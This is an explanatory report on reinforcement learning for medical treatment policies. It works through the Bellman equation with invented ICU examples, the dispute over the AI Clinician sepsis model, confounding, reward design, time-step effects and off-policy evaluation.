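# Interpretable and Robust Treatment Policies in Healthcare Reinforcement Learning

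## What is a learned treatment policy, and what should it be held to?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for repeated decisions with delayed consequences. A program receives a description of a situation, chooses an action, and receives a score for what follows. It adjusts its choices to maximize the total score over time. In medicine, the situation is a patient's condition and the action is a treatment. The result is a treatment policy, a rule that maps what clinicians currently know about a patient to a treatment or to probabilities over several treatments.

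*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) surveys applications including sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail), glucose control in type 1 diabetes, mechanical ventilation and chemotherapy dosing. A narrower systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), found 46 studies from 2014 to 2024, with a sharp rise after 2020. Few policies have come close to being used with patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes a literature made up mostly of policies that researchers developed and evaluated on old records.

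### One patient, a decision every four hours

A hypothetical 67-year-old woman is in intensive care with an infection that has lowered her blood pressure. She is on a drip of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Her kidneys and brain don't get enough blood if the dose is too low, but too high a dose can cut off the blood supply to her fingers and gut or disturb her heart rhythm. Every four hours, the team raises the dose, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

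Her *state* is her recorded condition at the time of the decision: age, heart rate, urine output, current dose, laboratory results, and mean arterial pressure, which is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. The record is imperfect and probably omits, for example, a nurse's impression that she looks worse than an hour ago. The *action* is the change of dose. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows, and a designer has to choose how to assign it. One designer might award a point for every four hours her pressure stays above 65 mmHg, a common threshold for concern, while another might award nothing until she leaves hospital alive.

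The patient's condition changes between decisions, partly because of the drug and partly for other reasons. The model describes these changes with transition probabilities, the chance of each possible next state given the present state and action. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* likens them to a prognosis. States, actions, rewards and transitions together make up a Markov decision process, which assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For our patient, that assumption fails if the state omits the four litres of fluid she had overnight. Adding the past to the state can always repair the assumption, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, but only what was recorded can be added.

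Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) modeled much the same problem with real patient data in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*. They used the records of 15,653 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure, divided into hourly steps and described by 123 variables. They allowed four actions: no treatment, fluids, a vasopressor, or both. They left out doses because they considered the main decision to be whether to give each treatment at all. They tried three rewards, one based on survival, one on the death rate among similar patients who had the same treatment, and one on the blood pressure that came next.

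### From rewards to the Bellman equation

The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards relative to immediate ones. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. Our patient's next three days contain 18 decisions, so a reward at the end of them keeps about 70 per cent of its weight if γ is 0.98, but only 15 per cent if γ is 0.9. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.98 because their rewards were sparse and they did not want to neglect distant ones. In earlier rounds they had tried 0.95 and 0.9, and the recommended treatments were the same.

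A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Its *value* in a state, V(s), is the discounted sum of rewards that a patient can expect from that state onwards if the team follows the policy throughout. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected sum if the team takes action *a* now, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. Q-values are useful at the bedside because the team can use them to compare doses. Once a program has the Q-values of the best possible policy, it can choose a treatment by picking the action with the largest Q-value.

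The Bellman optimality equation is the condition that those best Q-values must satisfy. In the notation of Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with the average over next states written out as a sum, it reads:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action being considered, and r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the patient is in state s′ at the next decision, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The max over a′ gives the value of the best action available in s′, and γ discounts that value. The star marks the Q-values of the optimal policy. In words, the value of a treatment now is its expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of choosing the best treatments from the next state onward.

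Here is an example with invented numbers. At eight in the morning, the team must choose between raising our patient's dose and holding it. Raising the dose lifts her blood pressure faster and earns 0.9 points immediately, against 0.6 for holding. By noon she will be either settled or strained, with a racing heart. Under the best treatment from then on, she can earn 8 more points if she is settled but only 4 if she is strained. If the team raises the dose, the two states are equally likely. If it holds the dose, she has an 80% chance of being settled.

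$$Q^*(s,\text{raise}) = 0.9 + 0.98\,(0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 4) = 6.78$$

$$Q^*(s,\text{hold}) = 0.6 + 0.98\,(0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 4) = 7.66$$

Holding is better, though it scores worse over the next four hours. With γ at zero the program would have raised the dose.

The 8 and the 4 come from the same equation, applied at noon. Because the equation has Q-values on both sides, a program solves it by repetition. It starts from arbitrary values, computes the right-hand side for every state and action, substitutes the results back in, and repeats. With γ below 1, the values converge to a single solution. Zhang and colleagues could do this directly because they had reduced the problem to 19 clinical situations in which doctors treated similar patients differently. They estimated each transition probability by counting how often one situation had followed another. When the state is a long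 list of continuous measurements, a program can't compute a separate value for every state. It then usually approximates the Q-values with a neural network, which is trained until the two sides of the equation roughly agree.

### Why a risk prediction does not choose a treatment

A treatment policy differs from the risk scores that hospitals already use. Perera and colleagues describe the difference as that between "what should be done" and "what will happen". A risk score that puts our patient's chance of dying at 30 per cent gives the team a reason to watch her closely, but they still have to decide what dose to give her.

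Entering each dose into a risk model and choosing the one with the lowest predicted risk can mislead. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic pressure of 120 and takes blood-pressure tablets, the model predicts an 11 per cent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If the entry is changed so that she takes no tablets, the predicted risk falls to 8 per cent. Doctors most likely prescribed the tablets to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk and which the model does not include. The lower figure is therefore no reason for her to stop taking them.

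Leaving treatment out of the model does not solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues also describe a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. These patients had done well because hospitals treated them intensively, so sending them home because of their low scores would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

Both models may be perfectly accurate as predictions. *From algorithms to action* (2022) argues that the gap between accuracy and usefulness for treatment is causal, so more data and more flexible algorithms do not close it. A Q-value is a causal quantity, since it concerns what would follow if the team gave this dose. It is therefore the right quantity to estimate, but it is not easy to estimate from records of what doctors chose to do, and Zhao warns against treating the Markov decision process as proof that this difficulty has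 gone away.

### Learning without trying things out

Textbook reinforcement learning is *online*. The program acts, records the result, revises its policy, and acts again. For our patient, this would mean giving her doses of uncertain benefit to find out what they do. In *offline* learning, as Levine and colleagues define it, the program learns from a fixed set of past records. The records come from other people's decisions, and the pattern of those decisions is called the *behaviour policy*. The new policy is not used on patients until training is over.

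Most treatment policies are learned offline because experimenting on sick people with an untrained program is unacceptable. Intensive-care units have also accumulated many detailed records, and the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis policy from 2018, was trained on such records. When mistakes do little harm, a program can reasonably experiment. For example, one that sends phone messages encouraging people to walk more can vary the messages at random and learn from the response.

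A program that learns offline cannot try a treatment to test its estimate of the effect. If clinicians rarely gave a high dose to patients like ours, the records offer little *support* for that dose, and any estimate of its effect is largely extrapolation. Judging the finished policy is hard for the same reason, because researchers have to use data produced under another policy to estimate how the new one would have performed, a task known as off-policy evaluation.

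### The older statistical tradition

Before deep learning, statisticians worked on the same aim under the name *dynamic treatment regimes*. A regime is a sequence of decision rules, one for each stage of treatment, and each rule takes the patient's history so far and returns a treatment. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) credits Murphy (2003) and Robins (2004) with pioneering the search for optimal regimes, those that would bring the greatest average benefit if the whole population of interest followed them. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) equates the decision rules with reinforcement learning's policies, clinical observations with states, treatment options with actions, and outcomes with rewards.

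So does the mathematics. For a treatment in two stages, *Optimising dynamic treatment regimens using sequential multiple assignment randomised trials data* defines

$$Q_2(H_2,A_2) = E[\,Y_2 \mid H_2,A_2\,]$$

$$Q_1(H_1,A_1) = E\big[\,Y_1 + \max_{a_2} Q_2(H_2,a_2) \mid H_1,A_1\,\big]$$

where H is the patient's history before a stage, A the treatment at that stage, Y the outcome after it and E the expected value. This is the Bellman equation with two steps, no discounting, and the full history in place of the state. The analyst works backwards: first a regression for the second stage, then one for the first stage that assumes the best choice will follow.

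The main differences are the kind of data and the number of decisions. The preferred evidence for a regime comes from a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), which assigns participants to treatments at random at each stage. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* calls this design the gold standard. Randomisation removes the problem illustrated by the woman with the tablets. But I-SPY2, a cancer trial, has two stages, while our patient faces 18 decisions in three days. With three options at each decision, there are about 387 million possible sequences of dose changes, and no trial could compare them all.

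### Five standards

A clinical team needs more than a high estimated value to justify following a policy when treating a patient. The team would also want to be able to read the policy (interpretability), know which errors in the data or the model it can withstand (robustness), limit the harm it can do (safety), see real benefit from it (efficacy), and know whether it suits patients and wards other than those it was learned from (adaptability). Each of these terms needs a precise definition.

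*Interpretability* has no agreed definition, as Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. A doctor may want to follow a single recommendation from the patient's numbers to the dose, or to read the entire policy and see how it would treat everybody else. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a treatment, and a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endings. Anyone can trace our patient's route through it in ten steps, but few people could understand the whole tree. Kohler and colleagues therefore measure these two kinds of interpretability separately, using the time a program needs for one decision and the size of the written-out policy.

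An *interpretable policy*, in the strict sense, is one that a clinician can read and follow in full. Anything more complex needs a *post hoc explanation*, an account produced afterwards of why the policy made a recommendation. Readable surrogates, which are simpler copies of a complex policy, fall between the two, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes them from policies that are readable from the outset. A surrogate needs to be checked for *fidelity*, how closely it matches the original. If the two agree on 95 patients in 100, a doctor who studies the surrogate will be wrong about what the original recommends for the other five.

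Kohler and colleagues distilled neural networks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies and found that greater interpretability did not necessarily reduce performance and sometimes improved it. Their tasks were simulated control problems and video games, so the results don't show whether the same is true of treatment policies.

Calling a policy *robust* means little without saying what it is robust to. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) covered 274 publications, mostly about prediction models, and found eight meanings of the term, from tolerance of missing data to resistance to deliberately manipulated inputs. Four threats matter most for treatment policies. The first is sampling error. If only a dozen patients like ours ever received the high dose, a few lucky recoveries can make it look like the best choice. The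 second is *hidden confounding*, which is distortion from factors that influenced both treatment and outcome but are missing from the data. If doctors gave high doses to patients who looked grey and clammy, and nobody recorded how they looked, the dose will seem deadlier than it is. The third is modelling choices, such as four-hour time steps or a particular reward, which can change a recommendation. The fourth is *distribution shift*, where the patients or their care differ from those in the training data, as they would in a hospital that starts vasopressors earlier.

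Protecting a policy against one of these does not protect it against the others. Ten times as many records would shrink the sampling error but leave the confounding unchanged. The recommendations of Zhang and colleagues held up across three discount factors and mostly held up across three rewards, which is decent evidence of robustness to modelling choices. But all their data came from one medical centre in Boston, so the results don't show whether the recommendations would hold up at another hospital. Zhao asks researchers to state the region in which a policy remains acceptable, which is more useful than asking whether the policy is robust.

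*Efficacy* is how much a policy benefits patients, normally compared with the care they already get. The reward is meant to represent that benefit, but survival is only part of what matters to patients; Frommeyer and colleagues add tolerability, ease of compliance, cost and quality of life. The choice of reward can reverse the recommendation. In one of the 19 situations that Zhang and colleagues examined, blood pressure was slightly low and the other measurements gave little cause for concern. Clinicians tended to give a vasopressor, and the policy trained to raise blood pressure also recommended one, but the two policies trained on mortality recommended no treatment.

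*Safety* concerns harm, and a claim of safety must specify which harm, just as a claim of robustness must specify what the policy is robust to. Zhao wants studies to name the failure they control, its time scale and the person with authority to step in. For our patient, a dangerous heart rhythm within the hour and kidney failure within the week call for different safeguards. A large negative reward is no substitute for a prohibition, because a program that maximises total reward can accept the penalty in exchange for enough small gains. Safety alone is also easy to achieve, since a policy that always hands the decision back to the clinician, which is called *deferral*, adds no harm of its own and no benefit.

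*Adaptability* is a policy's ability to fit new patients and changed practice. It overlaps with robustness to distribution shift, but a robust policy performs acceptably in a new hospital without changes, whereas an adaptable one can be refitted there without exposing patients to undue risk during the process. A policy may need refitting even in its original hospital, because using it changes which states patients reach, and some of those states may be rare in the old records.

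These standards can conflict. Suppose the hospital caps the vasopressor dose for safety, and our patient reaches the cap with her blood pressure still low. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that among 100 such patients a higher dose would save eight from kidney failure and give three others a life-threatening heart rhythm. The cap protects those three patients but leaves the other eight to develop kidney failure, so it makes the policy safer on the harm the hospital named but less effective overall. Better data would make both figures more precise, but the hospital would still have to decide how many cases of kidney failure count as much as one dangerous heart rhythm before it could say whether the cap is justified.

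## Why can a policy learned from past records be wrong?

All five standards depend on estimates of what each treatment does, and a program can get them wrong even when the records are accurate and plentiful. The AI Clinician, the sepsis policy from 2018, is a good case to study because its developers published their methods in detail, critics attacked those methods within months, and the developers responded.

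### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, describes a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for adults with sepsis in intensive care. The data came from 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital. The team divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, including age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted similar blocks into 750 groups, which became the states. The actions were the 25 combinations of five dose levels for each treatment (none, and four ranges of dose).

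The only rewards were 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if the patient had died, with a discount factor of 0.99. The team counted how often one state followed another under each treatment, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and solved for the best policy. They did this 500 times, using a different random 80 per cent of the records each time, and kept the policy with the highest cautious estimate of value on the remaining 20 per cent.

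They then tested the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated its value at 84.5 and that of the doctors' actual treatment at 56.9. Ignoring discounting, those values correspond to about 8 and 22 deaths per 100 patients. That would be an extraordinary gain in a disease for which, as the team noted, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, whereas the doctors gave them 17 per cent of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones. The team concluded that the policy's choices were reliably better on average than the doctors', but called for prospective trials.

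Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original charts, a policy of never giving either treatment outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the scoring method discards patients whose real care differed from the policy, so it scores a no-drug policy only on patients well enough to need no drugs. They denied that their own policy had benefited from this, because it prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do. That shows their policy did not score well merely by withholding treatment, but it does not show that the two headline scores were calculated on comparable patients.

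Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using one-hour blocks and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that the example was a single case. They were right, so the rebuild is weak evidence about the original. The criticisms of the design are more serious, and some of the system's makers shared them.

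### Hidden confounding

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a short guide for readers of such studies, opens with the question of whether the program has every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. In sepsis, for example, early fluids can look harmful because the sickest patients may get them first.

In an invented example, a hospital treats 200 patients, half of them severely ill, and its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases. The drug helps both the severely ill patients and the others.

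| Patients | Treated | Deaths if treated | Untreated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| 100 mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

If the record omits severity, the program sees only the bottom row. With the AI Clinician's reward, and again ignoring discounting, it computes

$$Q(\text{treat}) = 0.67 \times 100 - 0.33 \times 100 = 34$$

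$$Q(\text{withhold}) = 0.82 \times 100 - 0.18 \times 100 = 64$$

and withholds the drug from everyone. Deaths then rise from 51 to 60. Treating everyone would have cut them to 45.

Checking that the model fits the data may not expose the mistake. Jeter and colleagues complained that nobody had shown how well the AI Clinician's transition probabilities matched real patients. Komorowski and colleagues replied with a simulation of 2.5 million virtual patients under the doctors' usual treatment, in which the death rate was 22.47 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in real patients. But the program in the example would pass the same test. Half the patients get the drug, so it predicts a death rate halfway between 33 and 18 per cent, which is 25.5 per cent and matches the real rate. The test shows that the model reproduces what happened under the old policy, but the results of a new policy depend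 on what would have happened under different treatment.

The low mortality among patients who received the recommended doses is weak evidence for the same reason. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a patient who got 800 mL more fluid than the policy advised may have been sicker to begin with. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another problem. The comparison averaged the gap between actual and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

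The AI Clinician had more information about severity than the program in the example, because its 48 variables included laboratory results and vital signs. It still lacked anything doctors noticed at the bedside but nobody recorded. Gottesman and colleagues stress that repeated decisions make this problem harder. Each dose changes the condition that prompts the next one, so an unrecorded factor can distort the estimates at every step.

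### A reward that omits what matters

The AI Clinician's reward is the same for all survivors. A patient who walks out of the hospital after four days earns the same 100 points as one who leaves after five weeks on dialysis. The points also come late, so the program has to work out which of up to 18 decisions led to them.

Jeter and colleagues argued that without any reward for blood pressure, the program could not learn the basic relationship between blood pressure and vasopressors, and might give the drugs to patients who did not need them. Komorowski and colleagues defended survival as the outcome that matters to patients. They noted that trials of different blood-pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term had sometimes made survival worse. Gottesman and colleagues also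 warn that a reward for blood pressure alone could teach a program to give too much vasopressor.

Many later studies combine the two kinds of reward. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out a version built on a score of organ failure from 0 to 24 and on lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen. Survival earns 15 points and death loses 15. A one-point improvement in organ failure earns 0.125 points, and each change in lactate earns

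$$-2\tanh(\text{new lactate} - \text{old lactate})$$

where tanh is a function that levels off, so that a very large change counts for little more than a moderate one.

Under this formula, a crisis followed by a slow recovery can score higher than no crisis. Suppose our patient's lactate jumps by 3 units in one block and falls by 1 in each of the next three. The jump subtracts 1.99 points and each fall adds 1.52, so her lactate ends where it started but she gains about 2.6 points, more than she would for a 20-point improvement in organ failure. A patient whose lactate never moved gets nothing from this part of the reward.

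Luo and colleagues tested how much such choices matter, using sepsis data prepared much as it was for the AI Clinician. They ran 17,550 evaluations, comparing ten policies under three rewards, nine scoring methods and 13 groupings of patients. The policies included several trained by reinforcement learning, one trained to imitate doctors, and deliberately naive ones such as random doses. The results varied greatly with the reward and the scoring method, and in some cases random doses beat the trained policies. Random doses are not good care for sepsis, so in those cases the reward or the scoring method must be failing. They call for a critical re-examination of reinforcement learning for dynamic treatment regimes, with agreed scoring methods and routine comparisons against naive and imitation policies, which many earlier studies had left out.

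Two projects from 2026 use language models to design better rewards. In *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026), the language model selects the measurements that matter for a disease and writes several candidate reward functions as computer code. Each candidate gives the patient's condition a health score, Φ, and rewards changes in it:

$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) - \lambda\,C(a)$$

Here C(a) is the intensity of the treatment and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. A crisis and a full recovery largely cancel out in this formula, because the fall and the rise are changes in the same score. The score also gives less weight to old measurements, since a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is poor evidence that a patient is stable now. Xu and colleagues chose among the candidates by checking, for example, whether patients with high total rewards had survived with stable organ function.

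The resulting policies scored 77.3 per cent higher than clinicians on sepsis, 66.7 per cent higher on ventilation and 60.3 per cent higher on dialysis. Those scores come from past records and the same family of scoring methods that caused the dispute over the AI Clinician, so they are not evidence that patients would do better. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the underlying difficulty that nobody can safely test a clinical reward on patients to see what behaviour it produces.

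Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, looked for the missing information in discharge summaries, which describe how well a patient recovered as well as whether she lived. A language model read the summaries and graded each stay from 1 (death after a rapid and perhaps preventable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). On 150 summaries it agreed with three clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The team then trained a reward function on pairs of stays, using the rule

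$$P(i \text{ better than } j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

where R is the total reward over a stay. Training adjusts the rewards so that stays with higher grades get higher totals.

Across 25,370 intensive-care stays, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.48 with days free of organ support, a measure of recovery, compared with 0.38 for a survival-only reward. Patients whose treatment resembled the resulting policy also recovered faster, and this resemblance was linked with mortality about as strongly as it was for policies trained on survival. The general pattern held in a second set of records from Amsterdam. Tan and colleagues present these results as associations, and confounding may affect the reward as well as the policy. In the example of the 200 patients, treated people would have worse discharge summaries on average because they were sicker. If the variables captured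 their severity poorly, a reward trained on those summaries could learn to penalise the drug itself.

### Coarse time steps

Suppose our patient's blood pressure readings over four hours are 75, 50, 70 and 77, with the recovery due to a vasopressor that a doctor started at the reading of 50. The average is 68, above the usual threshold of 65, so the four-hour block shows a patient with acceptable pressure receiving a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warned that a program could learn from such blocks to give the drug to people with normal pressure. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and described it as a first compromise between the available data and the ability to follow rapid changes.

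Researchers can avoid this mix-up by describing the patient only with measurements from the previous block, so that nothing recorded after a decision can appear to have prompted it. But this creates a different error. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured it in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, using the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips. They looked for cases in which a high glucose reading led staff to raise the insulin rate, or a low one led them to reduce or stop it. Staff typically took 14 minutes to respond to a high reading, so the reading and the response usually fell into the same block. The program then matches the new insulin rate with the glucose from the block before, and treats the high reading as having happened after the insulin went up. Cause and effect were reversed in more than 70 per cent of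 these pairs, and longer blocks made the problem worse.

To test whether this harms a policy, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, a third of them children and a third adolescents. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for testing automated insulin systems. Decisions came at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. A program trained in the simulator acted as a competent but imperfect doctor and produced the "past records". The team prepared these records in four ways: with their original timing, as a decision every 10 minutes, in two-hour blocks and in four-hour blocks. They trained three offline algorithms on each version, including one that only imitated the simulated doctor, and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients not used in training.

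When trained on the original timing, the two algorithms that tried to improve on the simulated doctor did so by a wide margin. When trained on four-hour blocks, all three algorithms did worse than the doctor, and up to 60 per cent worse than the same algorithms trained on the original timing. The researchers also scored the policies on the past records, as they would have to with a real hospital's data. For policies trained on blocks, these scores were 1.5 to 3 times better than the results in the simulator, so a team relying on them could have taken a harmful policy into a trial.

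The effect may differ in size for sepsis. The trial's decisions came about every 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour block merged three or four of them. Their timing was also random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The trial did not cover methods like the AI Clinician's, which build an explicit table of transitions. Still, Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed had regrouped their data into regular intervals, as the trial did. They recommend keeping the original timing and discounting by the time elapsed, so that a reward after an interval Δt is multiplied by γ^Δt.

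*Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that, in sepsis, changing the length of the time step could significantly alter the learned policy. So could changing the input variables, the reward, or the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training and has no clinical meaning.

### States that merge unlike patients

The AI Clinician assigns each patient to the nearest of its 750 clusters, based on all the variables together. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) explains that some of a patient's measurements will be closer to the cluster's average than others, and that the recommendation best fits patients who are typical of the cluster. A patient can match the average on most variables and still differ on the one that should decide the dose.

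Jeter and colleagues added that a state built from a single block cannot show a trend. A patient whose pressure has climbed from 55 to 68 and one whose pressure has dropped from 85 to 68 may be assigned to the same cluster. A doctor would see the difference and probably treat only the second patient more aggressively. The program doesn't distinguish between the two patients, so it attributes any difference in their outcomes to the difference in treatment.

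Merging patients in this way can therefore create hidden confounding even when the record contains the confounder. Suppose the clusters sort the 200 patients from the earlier example by severity with 80 per cent accuracy. Among those labelled severe, 38 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 30 per cent of untreated patients. Among those labelled mild, the figures are about 23 and 12 per cent. The drug looks harmful in both clusters, even though it helps both severe and mild patients.

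Using more clusters would separate patients better but leave fewer in each. Komorowski and colleagues used 750 for the AI Clinician because they expected more than 1,000 to leave many states nearly empty. Even so, 750 states and 25 treatments make 18,750 combinations, and the training records held an average of only about ten blocks for each. As reassurance, they reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, a recommendation might rest on 13 blocks or fewer, because an average state held about 260 blocks and doctors had chosen the recommended treatment at most 5 per cent of the time.

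## How well can past records show that a policy is better?

Off-policy evaluation methods score a new policy using records of patients whose doctors chose the treatments, and these methods fail in different ways. A published score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it and how many patients effectively contributed to it.

### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling uses only what happened to real patients. It gives more weight to those whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. The weight of patient *i* is a product with one factor for each decision:

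$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here π is the new policy and μ is the behaviour policy. If the new policy would give a certain dose 60 per cent of the time and doctors gave it 30 per cent of the time, a patient who got that dose has a factor of 2 for that decision. With G for a patient's total discounted reward and *n* for the number of patients, the ordinary and weighted estimates are

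$$\hat V_{IS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i G_i \qquad\qquad \hat V_{WIS} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The ordinary estimate is right on average if the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and if doctors sometimes gave each treatment the policy would choose. A single estimate can still be far off. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate vary less and keeps it within the range of observed outcomes, but introduces some bias. For example, if only one patient has a nonzero weight, this estimate equals that patient's outcome.

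Most treatment policies recommend one treatment in each state. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a paper on allocating limited resources, points out that each factor in the weights is then either zero, if the doctor chose another treatment, or 1/μ, if the doctor chose the recommended one. The factor 1/μ is very large when doctors rarely chose that treatment. A single disagreement between doctor and policy during a stay makes the whole product zero, which is why the AI Clinician's scoring method discarded patients whose care had differed from the policy.

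Suppose a hospital scores such a policy on six patients, each with three decisions. Three patients got a different treatment at some point, so their weights are 0. Two got the recommended treatment each time, but in situations where every doctor would have given it, so their weights are 1. The sixth also got the recommended treatment each time, in situations where doctors were evenly split, so that patient's weight is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The *effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted patients would carry about as much information:

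$$ESS = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(0+0+0+1+1+8)^2}{0+0+0+1+1+64} = \frac{100}{66} \approx 1.5$$

The hospital's six records provide only about as much evidence as one and a half patients would. Suppose survival scores 100 and death −100, as for the AI Clinician, and that one of the two patients with weight 1 lived and the other died. The weighted estimate is then 80 if the sixth patient lived and −80 if that patient died.

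### Why long stays make this worse

The chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy throughout a stay shrinks with each decision. If doctors choose the recommended treatment 80 per cent of the time, about 18 patients in 1,000 will receive it at all 18 decisions of a three-day stay.

Policies that assign probabilities to several treatments avoid factors of zero, but the effective sample size can still shrink sharply. Suppose doctors are evenly split between two options at each decision and the new policy prefers one of them 70 to 30. Each factor is then 1.4 or 0.6, and over 18 decisions the effective sample size falls to about 7 per cent of the patients. If doctors were just as divided but made a decision every hour over the same three days, it would fall to about one patient in 44,000. Following the advice of Frost and colleagues to keep the original timing of decisions can therefore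 make a policy harder to evaluate, because a finer record of care usually has more decisions in it.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) uses a large registry to study drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. In one of its evaluations, 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of only 93.6, or 0.21 per cent. A common rule of thumb is that the effective sample size should be at least 10 per cent of the number of patients. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

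Researchers can make the weights less extreme. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis study, multiplies each reward only by the factors for decisions made up to that point, since later treatment can't have caused it. It also caps each factor at 10, which makes the estimate steadier but gives too little weight to patients who got treatments that the new policy favors much more than ordinary care does. The study also converts the policy's scores into probabilities, so that lower-ranked treatments keep some chance of being chosen. The estimate applies to this randomized policy, which differs from always following the top recommendation, as a hospital might.

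The denominator μ is another source of error, because researchers have to use a model to estimate the probability that a doctor would have given a treatment. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that poorly calibrated models of μ could make the results highly inaccurate even in a simple navigation task. Small errors multiply over a series of decisions. If the true probability is 0.80 and the model estimates 0.72 each time, the weight is nearly seven times too large after 18 decisions.

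### Predicting outcomes, and correcting the predictions

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights altogether. It trains a model of the new policy's Q-values by repeatedly fitting it to the target

$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s',a')$$

where Q_k is the model from the previous round. This is the Bellman equation from earlier in the report with one change. Instead of assuming the best treatment at the next decision, it assumes the treatment that the policy under test would choose. For the woman on the vasopressor drip, holding the dose was worth 7.66 if the best treatment followed. If the policy under test would handle the strained state less well, so that it was worth 3 points instead of 4, holding the dose would be worth 0.6 + 0.98 (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3) = 7.46. Averaging such values over patients' first states gives the policy's estimated value.

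Estimates from a model of outcomes are much steadier because all the patients contribute to them. But when the policy recommends something doctors rarely did, the model has to extrapolate, and the steadiness of the estimate can hide this. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) used models of outcomes to study a related problem, when to move patients out of intensive care. It describes some of its estimates for long stays as too extreme.

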